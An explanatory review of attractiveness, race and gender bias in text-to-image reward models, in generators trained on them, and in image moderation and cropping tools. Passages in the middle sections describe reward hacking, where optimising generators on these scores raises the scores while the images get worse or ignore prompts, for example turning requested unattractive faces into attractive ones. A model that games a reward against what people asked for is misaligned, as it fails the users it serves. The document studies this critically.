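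The effect on a real leaderboard would probably be much smaller, because many prompts don't involve faces and competing generators don't differ this much in how attractive their faces are. If one generator's faces are 10 points more attractive than another's, the rough line above gives it a lead of 31 Elo points, or wins in 54.5 per cent of comparisons between faces. Annotators classed 38 per cent of ImageReward's prompts as being about people. If the same share of a leaderboard's comparisons show faces and the generators are otherwise equal, the first one wins 51.7 per cent overall. That is a lead of about 12 Elo points, which could still decide a close ranking.

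Nobody has measured this on an actual leaderboard, but developers do train their generators on human preferences. Mannering and colleagues checked the 18 models on LMArena's open-weight image leaderboard in August 2026 and found that 10 had received such training, 3 had not, and the documentation for the other 5 was unclear on this point.

### Editing one attribute at a time

To test the reward models, the researchers took 100 faces from CelebA-HQ and edited them with a diffusion autoencoder, a model that encodes a picture as numbers and can turn altered numbers back into an edited picture. Every face in CelebA-HQ is labelled for 40 attributes, such as "young", "chubby", "wearing lipstick" and "attractive". The researchers edited each face for each attribute at four random strengths, some increasing the attribute and others reducing it, which produced 16,000 images.

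Each reward model then scored every image with the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows the correlation between the scores and the strength of the edit. MPS is a human preference model trained on several separate criteria.

| Model | Correlation with "attractive" | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | chubby −0.58, oval face 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | young 0.56, oval face 0.55 |
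| HPSv3 | 0.52 | oval face 0.47, chubby −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | pointy nose 0.49, chubby −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes −0.39, wearing necklace −0.34 |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | between −0.31 and 0.31 | blond hair 0.37, pointy nose 0.35 |
| CLIP | between −0.27 and 0.27 | heavy make-up −0.33, bushy eyebrows 0.33 |

The last two models are controls. CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, and the LAION aesthetics predictor scores a picture's beauty without seeing a prompt. The researchers published only the five strongest correlations for each model, and "attractive" wasn't among them for either control, so the table gives a range.

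For four of the five human preference models, "attractive" had the highest correlation of all 40 attributes, although in MPS it tied with "pointy nose". By contrast, ImageReward's correlation was 0.30, and the LAION predictor's could be at least as high, so the audit doesn't clearly separate ImageReward from that control.

A high correlation doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. If the edit raised every face's score by the same tiny amount and nothing else changed the scores, the correlation would be close to 1. To find out how much attractiveness matters, you'd need to compare how far a typical edit moves the score with how far the score falls when a picture has an extra finger or ignores the prompt.

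The caption also affects the bias. Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with no caption, with captions that named the edited attribute, and with detailed captions that a language model wrote for each image. The detailed captions generally lowered the correlation with attractiveness, and for ImageReward they eliminated it, which may be because they give the model more to check. Users often write detailed prompts, so the results for the generic caption probably overstate the bias in normal use.

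### What "attractive" means in this test

The editor learned what "attractive" means from labels that people gave to celebrity photographs. If the celebrities labelled attractive were also younger, slimmer and more often women, an edit towards "attractive" will also make a face younger, slimmer and more feminine. PickScore's other correlations suggest that this happened, because its scores also rose with edits for "young" (correlation of 0.56), "arched eyebrows" (0.52) and "wearing lipstick" (0.51). The audit can't show whether PickScore gives higher scores for beauty, youth or make-up, or whether the editor changes all of them together.

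Race and gender also affect these scores. Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched sets of faces that differed in race and gender, and found that ImageReward and the HPS model they tested generally ranked white people highest. ImageReward's result shows that a model with a weak preference for attractive faces can still have other biases.

The edits could also have changed image quality. If the editing model was trained on many more attractive faces than plain ones, it may draw attractive faces more cleanly, and the reward models would be right to score those images higher. The researchers concede that they can't rule this out from the edited images alone.

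They therefore tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs, choosing it because the other preference models had trained only on generated images. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in both CelebA-HQ and SCUT-FBP5500, a collection of faces that people rated for beauty from 1 to 5. Editing errors can't explain these correlations. But a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in scores, and better photography or younger faces could explain some of that.

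The researchers also fitted a lasso regression, which predicts the score from all 40 attributes but penalises the model for each one it uses. As the penalty λ rose, "attractive" stayed in the model until λ = 0.63, while the next two attributes, "wearing hat" and "oval face", dropped out at 0.25. When attributes are on the same scale, the last one left is always the one with the strongest simple correlation with the score, so the fact that "attractive" lasted longest adds nothing to its correlation of 0.35. The large gap between first and second place is more informative, because it shows that the other labels, including "young", predict little once "attractive" is in the equation. Age could still affect the score, though, because the "attractive" label may already contain most of the information about it.

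A better test would compare women with women of the same age, and men with men of the same age. If the correlation stayed near 0.35 within those groups, youth and femininity couldn't be the main explanation.

### Where the preference comes from

Developers built several of the human preference models by training CLIP further on people's choices. For example, Kirstain and colleagues made PickScore from a version called CLIP-H in less than an hour of training. If CLIP doesn't particularly favour attractive faces and PickScore does, the preference probably came from the further training. The correlation for lipstick was −0.31 for CLIP and +0.51 for PickScore, which fits this explanation. The comparison would be stronger if the researchers had tested each preference model against the exact version of CLIP it started from.

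The LAION predictor is a poor control for this purpose because it was trained on human ratings, although Mannering and colleagues say that it wasn't trained on human preference data. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the training data to three sets of rated images. About 60 per cent of the images are from an online photography competition, where users voted on one another's entries. Another 34 per cent are generated images that 294 AI enthusiasts rated, and the rest are pictures of logos that 18 volunteers rated. The predictor's creator, Christoph Schuhmann, weighted the three sets by his own "subjective taste".

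The predictor may also give higher scores to images of women. Developers used it to select images for training generators such as Stable Diffusion. Taylor and colleagues compared the captions of images that scored at least 6.5 with those of a much larger set that scored at least 4.5. Of the identity terms they searched for, "woman" and "women" were the most likely to appear in the captions of high-scoring images, whereas images with captions about men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to drop out. The predictor's scores for faces rose with blond hair, earrings and arched eyebrows and fell with moustaches. Mannering and colleagues saw no pattern in these results, but they may reflect a preference for feminine faces.

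Taylor and colleagues didn't test whether the predictor prefers attractive faces, which is a separate question. Pictures with captions about women may also differ from pictures of men in style and subject. The predictor's preferences also extend well beyond pictures of people. It scored 208 of 214 paintings by Edouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, at 6.5 or higher, but only one of 762 works by Picasso. Of nearly 250,000 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, 177 scored that high, and none were from the museum's African, Egyptian or Islamic collections.

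Human ratings don't always produce a strong preference for attractive faces. The kind of images people rate may matter as much as the use of human raters. Contest voters compare photographs on a theme, such as skyscapes, while users of an image generator often choose between two versions of the same portrait. The resulting preferences are quite different. In Kirstain and colleagues' test, the LAION predictor was no better than random guessing at predicting which image Pick-a-Pic's users would choose.

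ImageReward has the lowest correlation, and its raters had the least encouragement to follow their own taste, which seems to support the idea that instructions matter. But unlike PickScore, ImageReward started from BLIP instead of CLIP, kept part of that model fixed during training, and used fewer comparisons. Any of these differences could have weakened the preference. Isolating the effect of the instructions would require training the same starting model twice on the same images, once with choices made for fidelity and once for aesthetic preference.

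A reward model could also learn to prefer attractive faces from raters who have no such preference. Pick-a-Pic's users often compared images from different generators, or from the same generator at different settings. If the generators that drew cleaner eyes and hands also drew prettier faces, users who cared only about the eyes and hands would still tend to choose the prettier face, and the reward model would learn to favor it. The user study makes it likely that raters' own taste contributes, but it doesn't show how much of the preference in PickScore or HPSv2.1 comes from that taste and how much from this link between image quality and attractiveness.

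### Multimodal models as reward models

Developers also prompt multimodal models to score generated images directly. In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) compared such models with CLIP, PickScore, HPSv2.1, ImageReward and the LAION predictor. They tested whether scores changed with a person's age, race, gender, nationality or religion, but didn't test attractiveness.

Each judge saw a picture of a person and the name of an occupation or field of study, and scored how well they fitted. The researchers edited the pictures to vary the person's identity. An unbiased judge should give every version the same score, so they counted the share of pairs in which the two scores differed by less than a set threshold:

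| Judge | Pairs with similar scores |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 84% |
| GPT-4 with vision | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 66% |
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 61% |
| CLIP | 57% |
| HPSv2.1 | 55% |
| ImageReward | 41% |
| PickScore | 31% |

PickScore appears far more biased than CLIP, as you'd expect if preference training adds bias, but HPSv2.1 hardly differs from CLIP. The measure can also make a model look fair when it can't tell images apart, because such a model gives them similar scores. LLaVA-1.5 7B has the best result in the table, but it correctly picked the image that matched a prompt only 51 per cent of the time, excluding ties. PickScore generally separates images by wider margins, which may be why more of its pairs exceed the threshold.

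Another of their measures is 1 − σ/μ, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and μ is their average. This doesn't work for reward models, because their scores have no natural zero. If a model's scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the result is 0.8. Adding 10 points to every score raises the result to 0.9, although the model would still make the same choices.

Chen, Du and colleagues also tested whether judges prefer a normal picture to one that is blurred or has a distorted face, limb or object. Leaving out ties, GPT-4o was right 99 per cent of the time, HPSv2.1 94 per cent, PickScore 90 per cent and ImageReward 82 per cent. Reward models therefore detect most obvious flaws when nothing else differs. The illustration with the two generated faces suggests that beauty can outweigh subtler flaws, but measuring how often this happens would take many such pairs.

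A multimodal model that replaces human raters may reflect one group's taste. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models' judgments of 31,220 images with existing ratings from people of different ages, genders and education levels. On visual appeal, 17 of the 19 models agreed more with women than with men, and 17 agreed most with people aged 22 to 25.

These counts don't show how much closer the models were to one group than another. Li and colleagues' similarity score is 1 when a model and a group choose the same category for an image, and about 0.31 when they don't (if the logarithms are natural). If a model agreed with women on 70 per cent of images and men on 68 per cent, its average scores would be 0.79 and 0.78, and it would still count as matching women's taste. Young women's ratings may also be closest to everyone else's, in which case almost any reasonable model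 would match them best.

The models' answers also changed when the prompt described the viewer. When judging the emotion in an image, 17 models matched women's answers more closely by default, but 17 matched men's more closely once the prompt stated a gender. A multimodal model's preferences are therefore less fixed than a reward model's and depend partly on the developer's prompt.

A model judge's preference for attractive faces may also depend on the question it is asked. In Hwang and colleagues' experiment, a beauty filter barely changed scores when judges had to check whether a picture matched its instruction. But developers often ask a broader question. *Seeing Through Preferences* prompts its model judge to rank images "as a human evaluator would", by overall preference and visual quality. If human evaluators prefer attractive faces, a judge that follows this prompt well should prefer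 them too. Giving one multimodal model the same pairs of faces with each kind of prompt would show how much of the preference depends on the question.

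## What happens when image generators are trained on these scores

When a developer trains an image generator to raise a reward model's score, even a weak bias toward attractive faces in that score can change what the generator draws.

### Why a small preference grows

Suppose a reward model scores portraits as r = q + 0.2a, where a is how attractive the face is and q covers everything else, such as sharpness and match to the prompt. Both are measured in standard deviations of the generator's usual output. If two pictures are otherwise equal and one face is a standard deviation more attractive, the preference formula gives that picture a 55 per cent chance of winning, which is a weak preference.

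A developer then trains the generator to raise r. Some training methods subtract a penalty from r, equal to β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new output has moved from the old. If a follows a bell curve, the best trade-off between r and the penalty raises average attractiveness by 0.2/β standard deviations. With β at 1, the rise is 0.2 standard deviations. Lowering β to 0.1 weakens the penalty, and the same reward model then produces a rise of 2 standard deviations, which makes the average new face more attractive than about 98 per cent of the old ones.

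Quality also rises, and faster at first because it has five times the weight. But quality has a ceiling, so once every hand has five fingers and the picture matches the prompt, most of the remaining gains have to come from features like a.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes reward hacking as reward scores rising while people judge the images to be worse. Hong, Kao and colleagues saw this when they trained the generator Janus-Pro on the HPS reward (*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Its HPS and aesthetic scores rose, but the colours in its images became unrealistically saturated and it got worse at placing the right objects in the right positions.

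The reward didn't prevent distorted objects either. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each containing one image with a visible distortion and one without, and HPS scored the clean image higher in only 108 pairs. Reward models did much better on the more obvious flaws in MJ-Bench. A generator therefore gains little reward by fixing subtle distortions, but can gain it steadily from vivid colours or a pretty face.

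### Fine-tuning and noise optimisation

Developers can raise the score by fine-tuning the generator, which changes its weights and so affects every picture it makes afterwards. Methods such as AlignProp and DRaFT calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the score, then move the weights in the direction that raises it. Hong and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, which has the generator make several pictures and shifts it towards those that scored well.

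Another option is to leave the weights alone and improve one picture at a time. An image generator starts from random noise, and different noise gives a different picture for the same prompt. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, adjust that noise by gradient ascent:

ε₍ₜ₊₁₎ = εₜ + η ∇[K(εₜ) + λR(G(εₜ, p), p)]

- εₜ is the noise after t steps, and p is the prompt.
- G is the generator, so G(εₜ, p) is the picture it currently makes.
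- R is the reward model's score for that picture and prompt, and λ is the weight on the score.
- ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the noise raises the bracket fastest, and η sets the size of the step.
- K keeps the noise close to the kind that the generator saw in training.

The last term is K(ε) = (d − 1) log‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖²/2, where d is how many numbers the noise contains and ‖ε‖ is its length. K is highest when ‖ε‖ = √(d − 1). The generator SD-Turbo starts from 16,384 numbers, so K pulls their length towards 128. But K depends only on length, so it has the same value for noise that produces an old man and noise of the same length that produces a young woman. It therefore does nothing directly to keep the person the same.

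The image with the highest possible score would probably exploit flaws in the reward model, so Eyring and colleagues stop after about 50 steps and add up four rewards (HPSv2, PickScore, ImageReward and CLIP) to keep any one from dominating. The studies of faces below use one reward at a time, which isolates each reward's effect but may exaggerate the effect of the recommended combination.

### A request for an unattractive face

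*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* tested both routes. Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on HPSv2.1, and a smaller generator of celebrity-style faces on PickScore. After each of three epochs (passes through the training data), they generated 5,000 images and estimated how attractive the faces were. Average attractiveness trended upwards in both generators.

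The estimates run from 0 to 1 and come from a model trained on human attractiveness labels. On celebrity photographs it hadn't seen, the model matched 81 per cent of the labels. Fine-tuning also removed drawing errors such as crooked eyes, which alone may raise a face's estimate. The experiment had no comparison run with a reward that ignores looks, so it can't show how much of the increase came from cleaner drawing.

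The ReNO test is harder to explain that way. The researchers gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and raised the HPSv2.1 score for 20 steps. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input, so a higher score should mean that the face fits the prompt at least as well. PixArt-α followed the prompt before optimisation, with an average attractiveness of 0.15, but optimisation raised that average to 0.87.

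The attractiveness of SDXL-Turbo's images rose only from 0.49 to 0.69. The model had followed the prompt less well before optimization, and its HPSv2.1 reward rose by about two standard deviations of its original images' scores, compared with seven for PixArt-α. If scores follow a bell curve, even the best of thousands of ordinary PixArt-α images would almost never score seven standard deviations above average. Gradient ascent reached that level in 20 steps, which is why it can bring out a preference that hardly shows in ordinary images.

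Mannering and colleagues also ran 50 steps on PixArt-α with requests for an unattractive face, a face and an attractive face, using 100 images for each. The faces in all three sets ended up very attractive, so the prompt's wording no longer made much difference to how attractive they were.

### Sexualised pictures and lost identities

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid and colleagues used ReNO to look for other unwanted changes. They prompted three generators for full-body photographs of men and women from six ethnic groups in 35 ordinary situations, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. They optimised the pictures for 100 steps with one reward at a time, and ran a classifier for sexual content before and after.

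PickScore caused the largest increase. The share of pictures the classifier flagged rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin, as a share of the visible person, also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The prompts included no request for this. The classifier's threshold was strict but the same for both genders.

Optimisation might change pictures in this way whatever the reward. To check, the researchers included a neutral baseline called Incompression, which uses the mathematics of JPEG compression to score only the amount of fine detail in an image and was not trained on human choices. (The main text describes a reward for more fine detail, but the formula in the appendix rewards less.) The researchers plot the baseline's results without giving figures, and the 19 and 7 points are before-and-after changes with no baseline subtracted. PickScore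 raised the rate most, and the comparison between rewards is still informative because each reward was tested with the same optimiser and generators.

To measure changes in race, the researchers first searched for noise that made a neutral prompt such as "photo of a doctor" produce, say, a Black woman. They aimed for 120 combinations of race, gender and occupation, though the search sometimes failed. They then optimised each picture and classified the person again by comparing the image with photographs of people who had stated their own race. The table shows how often someone who wasn't white before optimisation appeared white afterwards.

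| Reward | Changed to white |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

White people almost always stayed white. When the researchers reversed the sign of λ to lower the score instead, people mostly kept their original race. Raising the HPS and ImageReward scores therefore seems to push the images towards white faces in particular. If any disturbance to the starting noise were enough to return the generator to its default doctor, lowering the scores should also have changed people's race.

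### Which of these changes are about attractiveness

Attractiveness, race, gender and age often change together in these experiments. But in Mannering and colleagues' ReNO tests with three prompts, a classifier labelled every face white both before and after optimization, so a change of race can't explain why the faces became more attractive.

Gender changes could explain some of the rise. Of the 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and 3 changed the other way. If the "unattractive" prompt had its proportional share of those changes, the average would rise by only about 0.2 even if every face that became female went from 0 to 1 on the attractiveness scale, compared with the 0.72 measured for PixArt-α. Age is a bigger problem, because nearly every face that changed age group became younger. The simplest check would be to recalculate the rise using only faces that stayed in the same gender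 and age group.

The drift towards white faces needs an explanation other than a preference for attractiveness. ImageReward only weakly prefers attractive faces, yet training on its scores turned three quarters of the non-white people white. Training on scores from CLIP, which has no clear preference for attractiveness, turned more than a third white. If a preference for attractiveness caused the drift, both models' scores should have produced little of it.

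The gender changes also depend on the prompt. Optimising for HPSv2.1 turned men in portraits into women, but when the prompt named an occupation, optimising for ImageReward turned more than 39 per cent of women into men. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that reward models tend to score people higher when they are shown in jobs done mostly by their own gender, a stereotype about work that has no obvious connection with looks.

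*From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of video generators, found that HPSv2.0 had a much larger gender bias than CLIP, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore didn't differ significantly from CLIP on average. HPSv2.1 and PickScore both strongly favour attractive faces, so the two biases don't have to go together.

The increase in sexualisation is harder to explain. Training on PickScore raised it most, although HPSv2.1 correlates slightly more strongly with attractiveness, so a preference for attractive faces doesn't seem enough to explain it. PickScore may have learned to favour sexualised images from what the anonymous users of Pick-a-Pic chose to generate and click on.

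### Prompts that ask for an ugly picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the conflict between beauty and instructions beyond faces. They had a language model rewrite 300 captions of everyday scenes to ask for qualities people usually avoid, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a bleak mood. Image generators then made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite. A large multimodal model judged which of the two better fitted the rewritten caption, and its judgments agreed closely with people's. The researchers then counted how often a reward model, given the rewritten caption and both pictures, preferred the better-fitting one.

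| Model | Picked the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which only match pictures with text, did best, so the prompts weren't too difficult for the preference models built on those two. HPSv3 did worse than chance because it kept picking the more beautiful picture.

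Facial expressions produced a similar result. When the prompt described an angry person, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher than a happy version of it in only 19 per cent of cases, compared with 96 per cent for BLIP. A generator trained on such a score would have trouble drawing angry or grieving people, though this isn't attractiveness bias in the narrow sense.

Guo and colleagues found this problem in DanceFlux, a version of the generator Flux trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. DanceFlux could draw happy faces but mostly failed at sad, angry and frightened ones. For about 64 per cent of the unpretty prompts, its picture fitted the request no better than the picture it had made from the ordinary caption. Preference training didn't always have this effect. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium followed unpretty prompts about as often after training on PickScore as before, although its pictures became more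 conventionally attractive.

The researchers also tested 2,928 real photographs in which blur, grain or harsh exposure seemed deliberate. For each one, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject. Even when the prompt asked for the photograph's style, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average. Under the preference formula, a gap that large predicts that people would choose the clean picture more than 99 per cent of the time.

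Paintings also scored badly. About 10,000 real artworks averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, which would put them tenth of twelve on a leaderboard of image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. This comparison is weaker than the one with photographs. HPSv3 learned from choices between pictures made for the same prompt, so its scores for a painting and an unrelated generated image may not be comparable.

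### What most users want

A developer could reply that most people like attractive pictures, so a generator should make them by default. There is good evidence for the premise. In user studies by Eyring and colleagues, people chose pictures SD-Turbo made with ReNO over those it made without it up to 77 per cent of the time. The ReNO pictures also matched their prompts better, so the result isn't only about beauty, but it shows that optimising these scores can give users something they want.

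An attractive face is a reasonable guess when a prompt doesn't mention looks, but optimisation gives nearly everyone the result that the majority prefers. If 60 per cent of users prefer the prettier of two faces, that face gets the higher score, and a generator that always maximises the score will draw it for the other 40 per cent too. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that generators trained on preferences repeat similar faces, styles and layouts across varied prompts.

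This may not happen with every method. Eyring and colleagues found that ReNO with four rewards made the images for each prompt slightly more varied. However, they compared whole images of many subjects, and these could become more varied even if the faces in them became more alike.

The reply fails when the prompt asks for an unattractive face, because most people's taste is then no longer a useful guide to what the user wants. A novelist illustrating a plain heroine or a charity making a poster about acne can't use a glamorous portrait. The rise from 0.15 to 0.87 probably counts as reward hacking by the definition above, since anyone judging the picture against the request should consider it worse.

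An image generator can serve these users without making its default images worse. Guo and colleagues report that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image can each make both conventionally beautiful pictures and deliberately ugly ones. This doesn't show that a developer can produce the same ability by training on HPSv3.

### How generators depict ugliness

Generators can mishandle unattractive people without any extra optimisation. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) made 5,984 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, whose developers say they trained it only on safe-for-work images. The prompts described men, women and non-binary people with flattering, neutral or unflattering features. Sixty women and non-binary people in Britain, all regular social media users, rated 1,200 of the images.

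Raters put 86.5 per cent of the people shown in the three lightest of six skin types, and 74 per cent in the 18 to 34 age range. They rated about 22 per cent of the images towards the sexualised end of the scale. Dinkar and colleagues expected the generators to resist drawing unflattering features, and some examples fit, such as women drawn with full lips when the prompt asked for narrow ones. But the ratings gave mixed results. Dinkar and colleagues report that pictures of women with unflattering features matched their prompts best, and that unflattering prompts led to more sexualised pictures.

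The direction of these differences is uncertain. The study used a function from the statsmodels software package that subtracts the first group's average from the second's, but its text describes the differences the other way round. Unless the authors changed the signs in their tables, unflattering prompts for women gave the worst matches and gave less sexualised pictures than neutral prompts did. The first result would support their original hypothesis. This reading would also remove the odd finding that flattering prompts produced the ugliest women.

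Users can also steer generators away from ugliness with negative prompts, which list what to leave out of a picture. Dinkar and colleagues note that published lists often include "ugly" and "disfigured". These prompts can therefore keep unconventional faces out of pictures even if nobody has trained the generator on a reward model.

### Harm to viewers

Much of this research stems from a concern that people who see idealised faces will feel worse about their own. The evidence is better for ordinary photographs than for generated ones. *Does Exposure to Thin Ideal Bodies Increase Self-Disgust?* cites a systematic review which found that pictures of very thin bodies can make viewers dissatisfied with their own. *Body talk and the internalization of the ideal body image* followed Japanese university students for four weeks. Women who saw more such pictures came to accept the thin ideal more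 strongly, and those who accepted it were less satisfied with their bodies.

Most of the evidence on AI images comes from surveys at a single point in time. *Impact of artificial intelligence-generated self-images on children's body image development* compared 302 children in Mexico. Those with high exposure to generative AI had an average body satisfaction of 2.1, against 3.0 for those with low exposure. Exposure may not be the cause, because children who already dislike how they look may be keener to generate better versions of themselves. The size of the link is also unclear. The published averages imply that exposure explains at least 12 per cent of the variation, but the study reports 9 per cent.

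*When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self*, a review of research on AI-enhanced pictures of oneself, includes two surveys with 780 users of beauty filters. People who wanted to look closer to their ideal used the filters more, which fits the idea that dissatisfaction comes before filter use. An edited picture of yourself may affect you differently from a generated picture of a stranger in an advertisement.

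No published experiment appears to test whether training a generator on human preferences makes its pictures more harmful to viewers. Researchers could generate pictures from the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, show each set to a randomly chosen group, and compare how the two groups feel about their own appearance.

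## Moderating images of people

A person's looks could distort a moderator's decision about a post they appear in, in either direction. A halo effect would make the moderator more lenient, so an insult or a dubious investment tip might seem more innocent next to an attractive face, much as students in Sigall and Ostrove's experiment gave an attractive burglar a shorter sentence. Rules against sexual content could have the opposite effect. If a model has learned to associate attractive bodies with pornography, it will flag attractive people's holiday photos more often than other people's.

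These errors can cancel out. Suppose a platform checks 1,000 harmless comments and 1,000 harmless holiday photos from attractive users, and the same numbers from plain-looking users. The table shows how many of each group's comments and photos it wrongly removes.

| Type of post | Attractive users | Plain users |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 20 | 40 |
| Holiday photos | 60 | 40 |
| All posts | 80 | 80 |

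Attractive users lose half as many comments but 50 per cent more photos, so an auditor who looked only at the totals would find no bias. Similarly, in *StylisticBias*, Kolli and colleagues found that multiple piercings lowered models' ratings of men by 0.023 and raised their ratings of women by 0.011. Piercings seemed to have almost no effect when the ratings were averaged over everyone.

The evidence for over-flagging is much better than the evidence for leniency, but most of it concerns gender and not attractiveness.

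### Classifiers for sexual content

Many platforms and dataset builders use "not safe for work" (NSFW) classifiers, which flag sexual or otherwise unsuitable images. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) tested three of them on two collections of photographs that should all have been acceptable. The table shows the false-positive rate, the share of acceptable images that a classifier flags.

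| Classifier | Women, web images | Men, web images | Women, everyday scenes | Men, everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| CLIP-classifier | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| CLIP-distance | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

Women appear in just over a third of the web images but in about nine in ten of those that CLIP-classifier flagged. Many of the flagged women were playing sport, eating or posing for a camera.

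The photographs of women and men weren't matched, so part of the gap could come from the pictures themselves. A collection scraped from the web may include more revealing photos of women than of men, so some of the flags on women may be correct. This probably affects the everyday scenes less, but CLIP-classifier still flagged women in those scenes more than six times as often as men.

Leu and colleagues hid random areas of each picture and measured how the score changed, to find out which parts mattered. For CLIP-classifier, the face mattered most in almost every flagged picture. In one, the score depended on a woman's face even though the man beside her was showing much more skin. This makes it less likely that revealing clothes explain the whole gap.

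CLIP-classifier also flagged 12.3 per cent of the web images of people aged 15 to 29, compared with 3.5 per cent for ages 30 to 64 and none of the 223 images of older people. A classifier that penalises attractive faces could produce this pattern, but so could one that associates young women with pornography whatever they look like. Leu and colleagues didn't measure attractiveness, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

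The researchers also didn't measure false negatives, the unacceptable images that a classifier lets through, because they lacked a reliable collection of such images and had ethical concerns about downloading one. This gap matters because a classifier that flags more harmless pictures of women may also catch more of the explicit ones. It would then be stricter with women, which is a different fault from being less accurate about them.

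Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024), in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, measured both kinds of error. They tested three other classifiers on 3,173 artistic nudes, all of which they considered acceptable. NudeNet flagged 8.3 per cent of the female nudes and 5.5 per cent of the male ones. Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, flagged 7.7 and 4.5 per cent respectively. OpenNSFW2 flagged about 35 per cent of each.

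Private Detector made the fewest mistakes on art, but it missed 28 per cent of a set of pornographic images. Its low false-positive rate therefore came mostly from being permissive about nudity in general.

The gender gaps here are far smaller than CLIP-classifier's. Perhaps a classifier relies on femininity as a sign of sexual content mainly when there is no nudity to detect, but this is only a guess because the two studies used different classifiers and different kinds of pictures.

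Over-flagging also affects people who don't fit a conventional ideal. Riccio and colleagues note that older software, which measured how much of a picture was skin, could misclassify people in bikinis, especially those with bigger bodies. A study that compared only attractive and plain faces would miss this.

None of these classifiers is a modern multimodal model that can read a written policy, and platforms may use something different. Riccio and colleagues also tested the three public classifiers on 143 artworks that social media platforms had removed. The classifiers flagged only between 22 and 48 per cent of them, so the platforms must have used stricter software, stricter rules or human moderators.

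In 2023, Guardian journalists tested tools from Google, Microsoft and Amazon and reported that they rated photos of women as more "racy" than similar photos of men. Social media platforms use this kind of algorithm to suppress explicit images, according to The Story Exchange's *New Investigation Reveals AI Tools Are Sexualizing Women’s Bodies in Photos* (2023).

According to Al Bawaba, Google's tool gave the highest score for raciness to one of the US National Cancer Institute's pictures of a clinical breast examination. Microsoft's tool was 82 per cent confident that the picture was "explicitly sexual in nature", and Amazon's labelled it explicit nudity. Amazon's label is the easiest to defend, since a picture of a breast examination can contain nudity without being sexual.

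The models were at fault here, although each platform chooses the score above which it hides a post. It isn't clear what the three companies changed afterwards.

### Who gets seen

A platform can also leave a post up but show it to fewer people. In 2020, The Intercept published internal TikTok guidance that told moderators to keep certain videos out of the app's "For You" feed (*TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor*). The listed flaws included "ugly facial looks", "too many wrinkles", "obvious beer belly" and a crack in the wall of the user's home.

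The document's stated reason for this human policy was that such videos might put off new users. It wasn't a halo effect, because nobody had to believe that plain people were more likely to break rules. TikTok said the rules were an early attempt to prevent bullying and were no longer in use. The Intercept replied that the document never mentions bullying, and its sources said the policy lasted until at least late 2019.

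TikTok also had strict modesty rules. A user who wore a bikini in a livestream away from a beach or pool could get a one-week suspension. An attractive woman could therefore benefit from the guidance on recommendations and still be suspended under these rules.

A policy like this can still affect moderation after a company withdraws it, because a model trained on moderators' past decisions can learn the old preference from them. The Intercept's report doesn't show that TikTok trained a model this way.

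At Twitter, by contrast, the fault was in a model. From 2018, Twitter cropped photos in its timeline around the point that a model predicted people would look at first. Users complained in 2020 that the cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter said in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* that its analyses so far hadn't shown racial or gender bias. But with only 200 comparisons for each pair of groups, the standard error was about 3.5 percentage points, so the analyses could easily have missed a small preference.

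Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021) repeated the test in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, with 10,000 comparisons per pair of groups. They joined two celebrity photographs side by side and recorded which person the model chose. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports that the model chose women over men 8 percentage points more often than an even split, and white people over Black people 4 points more often.

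Yee and colleagues point out that two people in a picture often have nearly the same score, but the software always crops around the person with the higher score. As with a forced choice, a tiny preference can then decide every result. If thousands of users share the same photo, they all get the same crop.

The closest test of attractiveness came from a competition Twitter held to find more biases in the model. According to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*, the graduate student Bogdan Kulynych found that the model gave higher scores to faces when beauty filters made them look slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned. This is evidence that looks affected a real platform's software, but the filters changed apparent age, weight and skin colour together. The score also measured how eye-catching a face was, not whether a post broke a rule.

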